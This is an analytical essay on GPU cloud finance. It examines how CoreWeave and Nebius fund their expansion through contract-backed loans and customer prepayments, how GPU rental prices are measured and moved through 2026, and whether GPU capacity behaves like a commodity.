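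Lenders seem to care more about who signed the contract than about the GPUs, even though people often call these loans "GPU-backed". In *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read the agreements for all seven of CoreWeave's loans clause by clause. Within the 2024 facility, investment-grade loans finance up to 90% of the cost of the equipment, while those below investment grade finance only 60%, at 13 percentage points above SOFR. Differences in the chips are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

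Two of the older agreements also require a safety margin. If the contracts are expected to bring in $1.4 billion over the rest of the loan, the remaining interest and principal cannot exceed $1 billion, and CoreWeave must repay any excess early. Contract income could therefore fall by up to 29% and still cover the debt. Under one of these agreements, if a customer negotiates a lower price or a shorter term, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders agree to change it. CoreWeave would have to cover any shortfall from other funds.

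The parent company also has to pay for whatever the deal loans don't cover. The newest loan covers at most 70% of capital spending, so the parent needs at least another $300 million for every $1 billion spent. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave's debt rose by $25.9 billion. Only about $8 billion of the increase, less than a third, was in the subsidiaries that hold the deals, where the cash from a particular deal is set aside to repay the debt. The other $17.9 billion was at the parent or was credit from equipment suppliers. The parent also guarantees nearly all the deal loans, so a failed deal could still hurt the rest of the company.

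### Guarantees, investments and prepayments

A lender may not want to rely on a young company's promise to pay rent for ten years. A larger company can reassure the lender by promising to pay if the young one doesn't, which is called a backstop. In August 2025, Fluidstack leased space from TeraWulf, and Google agreed to cover up to $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, Google received the right to buy about 8% of TeraWulf. TeraWulf could then borrow against Google's credit as well as Fluidstack's. Microsoft provides similar reassurance when it rents capacity from a neocloud and sublets it to a lab, because Microsoft owes the rent even if the lab can't pay.

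Nvidia supports neoclouds in two ways. In September 2025 it agreed to buy, until April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That gives CoreWeave a useful but low revenue floor, at about $1 billion a year compared with annual revenue of $13 billion. In January 2026 Nvidia also invested $2 billion in the company's shares, which helped CoreWeave pay for the part of each purchase that loans don't cover. Nvidia benefits too, because CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs, and critics call such deals circular financing.

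Customers have also become a source of financing. CoreWeave said on its November 2026 earnings call that customers had prepaid on 70% of that year's deals, in some cases for the entire contract. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. Borrowing that sum at 7.9%, its average cost of debt, would cost about $710 million a year in interest.

These prepayments don't count as debt, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) points out, but CoreWeave still has to deliver the computing on time and will collect less cash later from the customers who paid early. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) calls prepayments the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise, unless they came with price concessions that the company hasn't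 disclosed.

### CoreWeave's third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion, 42% higher than in the previous quarter. Its adjusted operating income was $379 million, or 10.4% of revenue. This is after depreciation, the charge for equipment losing value, but before interest and share-based pay. Interest was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income, and CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million, compared with $110 million a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

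The interest is large because CoreWeave has been borrowing quickly. It had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September, more than double the $21.6 billion at the end of 2025.

CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash. Customers' advance payments added $2.13 billion to that figure and a rise in unpaid customer bills reduced it by $1.74 billion, so the business would have generated some cash without either effect. But the company spent $9.44 billion in cash on equipment to grow, which left a gap of $7.47 billion. The gap had been $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $5.7 billion in the second.

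CoreWeave's backlog reached $132.5 billion, up from $104 billion in June. That is about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, but the company can't earn it until it has the capacity to serve the contracts. It had over 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power, of which just over 1.7 gigawatts was active. Contracted power was 2.9 gigawatts a year earlier, according to FactSet's *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). During the latest quarter, contracted power grew by more than 900 megawatts and active power by only about 200.

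CoreWeave raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion and now expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, almost three times its revenue. It kept its forecast for active power at the end of the year at over 1.85 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub infers that the extra revenue comes from higher prices and a different mix of contracts. This is good for profits while it lasts, but it does little to work through the backlog.

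### Nebius and the largest customers

Nebius is about a quarter of CoreWeave's size and growing faster:

| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,661 million | $981 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 168% | 571% |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Net loss as a share of revenue | 19% | 4% |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 30% | 33% |

Nebius earned half of its revenue for the first nine months of the year in the third quarter, going by the totals in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*. Revenue grew this fast despite construction delays, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

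Despite the profits in that headline, Nebius made a net loss. Its adjusted EBITDA was $466 million, nearly half of its revenue, but EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out most of the cost of buying chips and of borrowing to pay for them. It isn't comparable with CoreWeave's adjusted operating income, which is calculated after depreciation. Even the two companies' net losses are only roughly comparable, because CoreWeave spreads the cost of a chip over six years, while Nebius spread it over four at the time of CoreWeave's 2025 accounts.

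Nebius' loss is also small partly because its largest spending is still to come. The company plans capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion and expects to break even by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). That budget is more than ten times its current annual revenue and, at Epoch AI's average cost, would pay for a little over a gigawatt of capacity. If Nebius borrows much of the money, its interest costs could approach CoreWeave's.

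Both companies depend on a few very large customers, though CoreWeave relies on them less than it used to. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and 67% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the largest customer's share was 30%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The companies' filings identify customers by letter, so it is unclear whether this customer is Microsoft. A single customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog had already fallen from about 85% at the start of 2025 to about 35% that autumn, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

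A 30% share still leaves CoreWeave exposed, and it understates how much the industry depends on the same buyers. Meta has committed up to $14.2 billion to CoreWeave in one order and $3 billion to Nebius, and Microsoft is a major customer of both. If Meta or Microsoft decided to rely on its own data centres, several neoclouds would lose business at once.

### Is it a sound business?

The case for neoclouds starts with how each deal is financed. A customer with good credit signs a take-or-pay contract, and its payments go towards the loan before the neocloud can use the money for anything else. CoreWeave repaid $1.06 billion this way on its three oldest deal loans in the third quarter of 2026. Once a loan is repaid, the company owns chips that it may still be able to rent out. Lenders have responded by accepting much lower interest rates. Customers are willing to pay billions of dollars in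 advance, which suggests that they expect to need the capacity.

However, a take-or-pay contract protects a neocloud only if the customer can pay. CoreWeave warns in its annual report that privately held customers, such as OpenAI, may have a higher risk of insolvency. OpenAI committed up to $11.9 billion in a single contract in March 2025. If such a customer ran out of money, demand for AI would probably be weak at the time, making it hard for CoreWeave to rent the GPUs to anyone else. Contracts with Microsoft or Meta are much safer, but those companies are the most able to build their own capacity when the contracts end.

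Critics look at CoreWeave as a whole. One analyst whom Dina quotes calls it "a structurally challenged business". At its third-quarter revenue, CoreWeave would need an adjusted operating margin of 23% to cover its interest, but its margin was 10.4%. Even the 15.9% margin it had a year earlier, before this year's price rises, wouldn't be enough. In 2025, CoreWeave's operations brought in $3.1 billion after interest, but it repaid $3.4 billion of principal, so it was already relying on new money to repay old loans. Its stock market value in November 2026 was $22.4 billion, less than half its debt.

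Fast growth may partly explain why CoreWeave's operating income doesn't cover its interest, because companies of this kind borrow for equipment before it earns anything. The company's forecasts give this some support. Adjusted operating income covered 45% of interest in the third quarter, and the midpoint of its guidance implies about 72% in the fourth. But growth doesn't explain the whole gap. Accounting rules let a company add some of the interest on unfinished projects to the cost of the asset, so the reported interest already leaves that part out.

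Lenders charge CoreWeave much less when a customer contract backs the debt. The company expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next contract-backed loan, about half the yield on its junk bonds, which no particular contract backs. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said CoreWeave did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at yields that high. That seems sensible, but such debt provided $14.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and contract-backed loans, customer prepayments and suppliers' credit would have to replace most of it.

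CoreWeave also has to repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion due that year as of June. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of this (43% to 62%) is outside the deal loans. CoreWeave can slow its expansion only so far to save cash, because most of the capacity it has promised to customers in its backlog doesn't exist yet.

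## What a GPU-hour costs and how the price is measured

Whether a neocloud can repay its loans depends heavily on what it can charge for an hour of GPU time, and that price varies widely even for a single type of chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists a median advertised price of $3.92 an hour for an H100 in early November 2026, but a provider called Lium charged $1.79. The price depends on the seller and the length of the customer's commitment, and each index covers a different part of the market.

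### Who rents for how long

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts by the length of the rental.

Short-term rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand capacity and spot capacity, which costs less because the provider can take the GPU back at any time. According to Sarı, spot prices for chips released between 2020 and 2023 were about 46% below on-demand prices in November 2026. Short-term rentals suit customers with small or unpredictable jobs. Many neoclouds offer them only on capacity left over after filling their longer contracts, though Runpod and Lambda have built businesses around short-term rentals.

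Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI labs and startups with AI products mostly sign for one to three years. One-year contracts also attract companies outside the AI industry and large buyers that can't get enough capacity elsewhere. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the one-year price as the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market.

Long-term offtake contracts last four or five years, and AI labs are the main buyers. A typical deal covers a cluster of 50 or 100 megawatts, or about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 GPUs. The lab often chooses the storage and networking and runs its own software on the machines. The neocloud can fill a whole site with one sale and match the term of its loan to the length of the contract.

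Most of the money is in contracts rather than short-term rentals, and offtakes account for a very large share. At $3 per GPU-hour, 24,000 GPUs would cost about $3.2 billion over five years, roughly the size of Meta's 2025 contract with Nebius. A startup that rents 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour pays $1.3 million, so about 2,400 of these one-year rentals would equal the five-year total.

The labs also affect prices in the rest of the market. In early 2026, they rented extra capacity on shorter terms while they waited for their new clusters. They also renewed their contracts for older H100s and H200s, so those GPUs did not become available to smaller customers.

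Customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour, because the provider has less risk of idle machines. Sarı put the median posted price of a B300 in November 2026 at $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 with a reservation. The H100 medians were much closer, at $3.92 and $3.26. The on-demand and reserved medians come from different sets of providers, so they only roughly indicate the discount any one seller offers.

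### Surveys, benchmarks and price lists

Buyers and sellers negotiate term contracts in private, so SemiAnalysis measures these prices with a survey. Every month it polls more than 100 neoclouds and other buyers and sellers of computing. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the result against completed deals. SemiAnalysis arranged some of these deals itself, which gives it good information but also a business interest in the market.

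The survey's prices assume that customers pay about a quarter of the contract's value in advance. If the advance reduces every later bill equally and the neocloud borrows at 9%, prepayment saves the neocloud about 3 cents of interest per GPU-hour on a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour, and about 8 cents on a three-year contract at the same price. A slightly higher quote with no prepayment may therefore be no better for the neocloud.

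Daily benchmarks can show changes that a monthly survey would miss. Silicon Data and Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, each publish one. Ornn's H100 price ranged from the mid-$2s to over $3 within 30 days in the late summer of 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes cites a separate index of completed rentals, which gives more weight to larger volumes and adjusts for extreme prices. That index stood at about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's reached $3.28. The price may have dropped, or the two indexes may measure different deals, so a single day's reading is weak evidence of a trend.

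Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. Sarı records them weekly, takes each provider's median for the month and then takes the median across providers, so a small marketplace counts as much as Microsoft. The method leaves out negotiated contracts, which account for most of the spending.

SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index that combines several kinds of price. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers get more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. For the H100, the index also includes the contract survey. SemiAnalysis says it rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. This keeps out errors but could also delay the index's response to a genuine jump.

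### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

Providers usually set a fixed on-demand price and change it only when too many GPUs are idle or nearly all are in use. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and charges $3 an hour for each. Customers rent 600 of them in January, 800 in February, 950 in March and all 1,000 in April. The company then raises its price to $3.60 in May. A price chart would be flat for four months and then jump 20%, although demand had risen by two-thirds by April. Utilisation, the share of GPUs in use, would have shown the increase from February.

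SemiAnalysis reports the same on-demand price range for H100s, $2.20 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, for every month from October 2025 to January 2026. In February, on-demand H100s were sold out.

Utilisation stops measuring growth in demand once every GPU is in use, because it can't rise above 100% however many customers the provider turns away. The contract price is then more useful, since buyers and sellers negotiate it for each deal.

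Outsiders rarely see utilisation figures, but some providers' price lists show which GPUs are available. On 5 November 2026, 30% of H100 listings were marked as available, compared with 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. These are minimums, because many listings don't state whether the GPU is in stock. They also count listings, each of which could stand for one GPU or thousands.

It is less clear whether short-term prices predict contract prices. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) writes that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Both could be right, since the prices buyers pay can change sooner than posted ones. But events in early 2026 don't fit Tunguz's rule well. The one-year H100 contract price began to climb in January, before the B200's surge on Ornn's index in March and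 April. The comparison isn't decisive because these are different chips, but Tunguz gives no data for the 90-day figure.

### The H100 since 2023

The table shows SemiAnalysis' H100 prices in dollars per GPU-hour. The last column is the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 |
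| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
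| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the composite index fell by 57% and the one-year contract price fell by 43%. The composite started much higher, probably because hyperscalers' on-demand prices were far above what contract customers paid. Prices for neoclouds that rented out GPUs under contract therefore fell less than the composite index.

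By March 2026, the one-year price had returned to its level in the second quarter of 2024, but was still well below its 2023 level. This fits SemiAnalysis' report that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

The composite index did not reflect this recovery. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while the one-year price rose 38%. Posted prices seem to have outweighed the contract survey in the index, so it showed no sign of a shortage.

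Even the survey may have understated how fast prices were rising. SemiAnalysis wrote that the one-year price passed $2 by late January, rose 15% to 20% by mid-to-late February and was set to rise as much again by the end of March. Those increases would bring it to $2.65 to $2.88, around or above the top of the survey's range for March.

Other measures suggest that H100 prices rose further after the spring. Ornn's index rose 22%, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September. The median advertised price was $3.53 in mid-October in one series and $3.92 in early November in another. H100 prices also rose in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

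### The B200 and the A100

The rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, has risen much faster than that of the H100. Tunguz reports that it rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April. The index reached $6.75 by 7 September. By November the median advertised price was $7.99. On 28 November, what EconoTimes calls the implied rental price was $9.52, though this may not be comparable with the earlier figures.

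The March figure looks oddly low. It is slightly below SemiAnalysis' one-year price for an H100 that month, although the B200 is a newer and much faster chip. SemiAnalysis also described customers that spring competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon. Ornn's index probably covered a cheaper part of the market, so some of the later rise may have been the index catching up with prices elsewhere.

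Tunguz links the jumps in B200 prices to the release of new AI models, which need newer chips. The link is plausible, but labs release major models so often that many price jumps would follow a release by chance. The gap between the prices of the B200 and the older H200 grew from $0.28 in November 2025 to $1.80 in late April and $2.19 in September. Tunguz reads the growing gap as a sign that older chips were losing value, but the H200's price also rose between April and September, from about $3.15 to $4.56. It rose by fewer dollars than the B200's.

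The H100's price has also kept up with those of newer chips, relative to arithmetic speed. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so its November list price of $9.32 an hour comes to about $3.70 per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the $3.92 for an H100.

The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, had a median list price of $1.94 per GPU-hour in November 2026, about half that of the H100. The A100 figure combines versions with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory.

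### What CoreWeave and Nebius charged

On its call about the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave said prices had risen about 25% across its products in July and another 10% later in the quarter. It said its older Ampere and Hopper chips, the generations of the A100 and H100, cost 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. The figures are consistent, because rises of 25% and then 10% compound to 37.5%, which is between 30% and 50%. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Can Raise Prices Twice in Three Months* (2026) had reported the same two rises in October.

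These are remarks to investors rather than a published price series, and CoreWeave benefits if people believe that old chips hold their value. Prices elsewhere partly support the remarks. If the one-year H100 price was about $2.40 in the second quarter, a rise of 30% to 50% would bring it to $3.12 to $3.60. The median posted price for a reserved H100 in November, $3.26, is within that range.

Nebius reported similar increases. In the second quarter, it held its first auction of computing capacity and sold Blackwell capacity for 15% more than its previous highest price, according to 龙 in *AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲！算力租赁价格大涨，短期合同溢价显著*. Prices for its older GPUs rose more than 30% from the first quarter.

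龙 also cites figures from the bank Morgan Stanley for the yearly value of Nebius' contracts per megawatt. If each megawatt of IT power runs 480 GB300 GPUs, it provides 4.2 million GPU-hours a year, so the contract values convert roughly as follows:

| Nebius contracts | Yearly value per megawatt | Implied price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for 2026 | About $12 million | $2.90 |
| Ordinary contracts, second quarter | Over $20 million | $4.80 |
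| Contracts of three to six months | Over $40 million | $9.50 |

The implied prices are close to the median list prices for a B300 in November, which were $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand. Customers who needed capacity quickly and for only a few months paid about twice as much as those on ordinary contracts.

Such prices apply only to new deals. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue comes to about $9 million a year per active megawatt, less than half the value of Nebius' ordinary new contracts. CoreWeave's older chips probably explain part of the difference, but most of its capacity is also under contracts it signed before the latest price rises. Its revenue will reflect those rises only gradually, as old contracts end and new capacity opens.

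### Falling prices in the same market

Some GPUs have become cheaper. In Sarı's index, the median price of chips from before 2020 fell 40%, from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

The falling index and CoreWeave's price rises refer to different "older" chips. Sarı's oldest group includes models such as the V100 and P100, which have too little memory for many current AI models. CoreWeave was talking about the A100 and H100, which companies still use widely. A shortage can raise the price of older chips that are workable substitutes for the newest ones, without raising the price of those that aren't.

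The measured trend also depends on whether larger sellers count for more. Suppose four small providers rent out 100 GPUs each at $2 an hour, and one large provider rents out 9,600 at $3. If the small ones cut their price to $1.80 and the large one raises its price to $3.75, the median price across the five providers falls by 10%, but the average price per GPU rises by 24%, from $2.96 to $3.67. An index of providers' list prices and a large neocloud's accounts could therefore show opposite trends in the same month.

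Listings can also be misleading in a shortage. GPUs rented for a year may disappear from the price list, which then over-represents GPUs that nobody wants because they are too expensive, too slow or poorly connected.

An index can also exaggerate a rise. The median price in Sarı's newest group of chips went from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group contains the B200, B300, RTX 5090 and AMD's MI300X, but probably only the MI300X was available to rent at the start. The MI300X cost $2.92 in November 2026, so most of the apparent rise comes from more expensive chips joining the group.

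Prices for the same chip also differ greatly between providers. In early November, an hour on an H200 cost from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft. Some offers include more memory or storage, or faster networking, and how much of the spread these differences explain is central to the dispute over whether GPU capacity is a commodity. Tunguz found that the spread for the B200 more than doubled between September 2025 and April 2026, and suggests that some of the cheapest capacity came from startups that had rented more than they needed.

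How easily customers could find GPUs in 2026 therefore depended on what they needed. Someone with a small job that could restart after an interruption had many cheap GPUs to choose from. But when SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

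## Whether GPU capacity is a commodity

Buyers can treat units of a commodity as interchangeable and pay a common price for them even if the units aren't identical. Crude oil varies in density and sulphur content, but traders sort it into grades and know roughly how much more one grade is worth than another. A refiner who buys a cargo of a known grade doesn't much care who pumped it, and can resell it if plans change.

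Whether GPU capacity is a commodity depends on how easily GPUs can be swapped for one another, not on how expensive or scarce they are. Oil was a commodity both when it cost over $140 a barrel in 2008 and when it cost under $20 in 2020. The rise in GPU rents in 2026 therefore doesn't refute the claim that GPU capacity is a commodity, and a future glut wouldn't prove it. People often merge oversupply with commoditization, as when SemiAnalysis describes investors as anchored to "a narrative of eventual oversupply and commoditization".

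### The glut of 2024

Cheah (2024) wrote in *$2 H100s*, an essay about how the first GPU shortage ended, that H100 rents were "becoming commodity-prices cheap". An H100 had rented for about $4.70 an hour at launch and more than $8 at the peak. By August 2024, people willing to bid for a few days or weeks of use could rent one for $1 to $2 an hour.

Cheah, who had co-founded a company that runs AI models for customers, attributed much of the fall to resale. In 2023, startups had reserved GPUs for three to five years, often paying in advance, because they planned to train their own models. Many then found it cheaper to fine-tune (train further) a free model such as Meta's Llama 3. Fine-tuning usually took at most 32 GPUs, while training even a small model from scratch took 128 or more. The startups had already paid for their GPUs, so any rent was better than none, and they sold the spare time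 through resellers. GPUs that were due in 2023 but had been delayed arrived at about the same time.

Cheah advised readers to rent H100s rather than buy them. Renters did well for about a year. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) still called it a buyers' market in March 2025, and the price of a one-year contract kept falling until October. But owners did better than Cheah predicted. Cheah calculated that a new H100 would lose money if its rent started below $1.65 an hour and halved over five years. The one-year price fell no lower than about $1.70 before it recovered.

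Cheah expected large clusters with fast networks to keep renting for at least $2.90 per GPU-hour even in the glut, because customers who needed them had no alternative. If so, an hour in a large cluster was already a different good from an hour on a single server.

### The argument in four premises

The case for calling GPU capacity a commodity goes like this:

1. Hours of the same chip are interchangeable across sellers.
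2. No single seller or buyer sets the price.
3. Trades follow a public price.
4. Buyers can switch to another seller or resell what they have bought.

Therefore GPU capacity is a commodity.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, because together they nearly restate the definition. But a premise can be true for a customer who rents one server for a week and false for a lab that rents 24,000 GPUs for five years.

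### Swapping the chips overnight

One test of the first premise is whether a customer could tell if the seller secretly moved their work to the same model of chip in another company's data centre. If not, the hours are interchangeable for that customer's purposes.

Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 GPU clouds for SemiAnalysis in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* and looked up who owned the internet addresses of the machines they rented. In many tests of smaller providers, the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon, which a customer might never have known without looking it up.

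The effect of switching providers depends on how many GPUs have to work together. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) modelled three workloads at a typical "gold" neocloud and a typical "silver" one, the next rating down, with both charging the same price per GPU-hour in each case.

| Workload | GPUs in one job | Cost of failures, gold | Cost of failures, silver | Extra total cost at silver |
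|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | 4,096 of 5,184 | 6.1% | 20.9% | 15% |
| Research with images, video and text | 64 of 2,048 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 15% |
| Answering queries | 8 of 512 | – | About 0.5% | Under 1% |

These are estimates from a model, though its inputs draw on SemiAnalysis' tests and customer interviews.

A customer using one GPU to answer queries would probably not notice a server failure, because software sends the failed server's requests to another one. Copying a model with 15 billion parameters to a new machine took about 35 seconds at the median provider in the ClusterMAX tests. It is less certain that a failure would go unnoticed with the largest models, because one copy may run on dozens of GPUs and a single fault can stop them all.

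A customer adapting a model on 64 GPUs might notice the difference between the gold and silver providers, but could easily mistake it for bad luck. If the gold provider has one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours and the silver has one per 15,000, as assumed in the cost model, a 64-GPU job would fail about every 16 days at the first and every 10 days at the second. Each failure would set the job back about 70 minutes at the gold provider and almost three hours at the silver, counting lost work and waiting. The 15% difference in the table comes mostly from storage, because the modelled research team keeps 25 petabytes of data and only the gold provider gives it a large discount. A team with a small dataset would save much less.

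A lab with a 24,000-GPU training cluster on a five-year contract would notice a change of provider within a day. At the same failure rates, some part of the cluster would fail about once an hour at the gold provider and every 38 minutes at the silver. Meta recorded a lower rate with Llama 3, one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, so the real intervals may be longer. The lab also helped design the cluster, and no other company is likely to have an identical one sitting unused.

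However, the 15% extra cost of training at a silver provider probably overstates the effect of the provider's own quality on cost. The model assumes that the customer's software can keep a job running through a failure at the gold provider but has to restart it from a checkpoint at the silver one. A lab with good engineers could use the better software at both.

Chips with the same name can also come in different racks. Some of the largest buyers of Nvidia's GB200, including Google, Amazon and Meta, chose pairs of 36-GPU racks joined by cables over a single rack of 72. The longer cables made the connections less reliable, and Nvidia took six or seven months after shipping the paired systems to release firmware that made them stable, according to Nanos and colleagues. A customer moved from a single rack to a pair in early 2025 would have had the same chips but a less reliable system.

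A seller can hardly replace one TPU cluster with another, because most TPUs belong to Google. It would have to substitute a different chip, and software written for TPUs doesn't run on Nvidia GPUs without changes. Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips, so a large lab can avoid depending on a single supplier, but it has to maintain software for each chip.

There is also no agreed exchange rate between chips. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, count at least five public meanings of "standard compute unit", a sign that buyers and sellers haven't settled on one. They compared two ways of converting chips into such units, one based on specifications and the other on measured performance. The results differed by about 10% for Nvidia's H200, 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. The exact gaps deserve little weight, because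 Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit and outsiders can't reproduce their measured values from the specifications.

### What the ClusterMAX ratings add

According to Nanos and colleagues, some analysts think GPU computing is already a commodity that buyers can compare by price alone. SemiAnalysis tries to show otherwise with its ClusterMAX ratings. Its testers rent machines, run sample jobs and interview customers, then rate each provider on ten criteria, including security, storage, networking and reliability.

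Some of the measured differences between providers are large. Installing a standard AI software package took about 3 seconds at the best providers, 8.5 at the median and 41 at one rated bronze. Downloading a 22-gigabyte bundle of Nvidia software took under 10 seconds at CoreWeave, which keeps a local copy, and more than four minutes at many bronze providers. Customers only do these things occasionally, so the delays themselves matter little. The testers treat them as warning signs because they expect a provider that gets simple things wrong to struggle with a training run lasting weeks. That is plausible, but the tests lasted about five days, which is too short to measure long-run reliability.

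Security problems are more serious, and a customer might not notice them. Nanos and colleagues report that mistakes in the network settings at two providers, FPT and Ori, let the testers see other customers' connections. The testers also simulated a hardware failure at Ori, and in 18 hours the system neither raised an alarm nor replaced the machine. The overnight swap can therefore make GPU-hours look more alike than they are, because the customer may discover a difference only after a security breach or hardware failure.

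ClusterMAX ratings resemble the grades used for oil, which also varies in quality, but they describe the company rather than the product, and companies change. Between November 2025 and September 2026, Google rose from silver to gold, Microsoft's Azure fell from gold to silver and Crusoe fell from gold to bronze, according to *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). The number of providers with a medal fell from 37 to 19, partly because SemiAnalysis raised its standards. Because a rating may change in less than a year, it is of limited use to a buyer signing a five-year contract.

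SemiAnalysis sells research on the differences between providers, so it has a reason to find them important. But its cost model puts the difference at under 1% for answering queries, which suggests the model isn't simply built to favour expensive providers.

### Who sets the price

SemiAnalysis tracked 323 GPU clouds in September 2026, up from 124 two years earlier. Competition is probably weaker than so many sellers would normally create, because five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing capacity and only 19 providers have a medal.

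Sellers set much tougher terms in 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that they could demand larger prepayments and choose when contracts started and ended, and that some large neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. These terms don't show that any one seller controlled the price, since wheat farmers also get better terms after a bad harvest.

Nanos and colleagues found that CoreWeave and Nebius consistently charge more than their rivals, which is better evidence of pricing power. If customers pay more only because they lose less time to failures, the premium is like the higher price of a better grade of oil. Under the cost model, a customer training a large model should be willing to pay a gold provider about 15% more than a silver one, or 60 cents more per GPU-hour if the silver provider charges $4. A premium well above what customers save would mean that the seller has some pricing power.

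The second premise matters less than the others in determining whether something is a commodity. OPEC's members can raise the price of oil by pumping less, but oil is still a commodity because none of them can charge more than the going rate for a given grade. Market power matters more for sellers' profits.

### Public prices and the unit of sale

The third premise is the weakest. Most GPU time by value is sold under private contracts, and the public indexes often disagree. Much of the world's oil is also sold under private contracts, but these commonly tie the price to a public benchmark such as Brent, so it moves with the market. A GPU contract usually fixes the hourly price for its whole term, so two customers can pay very different amounts for the same hour on the same type of chip if one signed in 2024 and the other in 2026.

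Short-term GPU rentals have public prices, but buyers can't always rent at those prices. When on-demand H100s sold out in February 2026, providers turned away customers who were willing to pay the posted price. In a commodity market, the price would have risen until everyone still willing to pay it could find a seller.

The GPU-hour may not last as the unit of sale. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, in *Agora*, surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found a move away from flat hourly rates. Some providers charge by the second, while others charge for each token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) or sell a guaranteed rate of output. Several bill separately for GPUs, ordinary processors and memory. These schemes are most common among services that customers can start and stop themselves, while frontier labs still negotiate for capacity in bulk. The survey covers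 price lists, so it can't show how much money each scheme brings in.

McDougall and colleagues argue that an hour is a poor measure of what a customer uses. They ran eight AI models on one server with eight B200s and found that use of a single resource varied by a factor of up to 45. Under their proposed system, a customer would pay 25% of the flat hourly rate for occupying the machine. The rest of the bill would depend on use of arithmetic, memory traffic and traffic between GPUs, with average use of each adding 25%. The total would be capped at 150% of the flat rate. A customer with average traffic of both kinds but only a fifth of the average arithmetic would pay 25 + 25 + 25 + 5 = 80% of the flat rate.

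The proposal would mostly help providers with room to grow. It lowers bills for light users and raises them for heavy ones, so total revenue rises only if enough new light users arrive. In simulations, revenue rose in 86% of cases where the provider served 15% to 30% of its potential market, but in only 10% of cases where it served over 60%.

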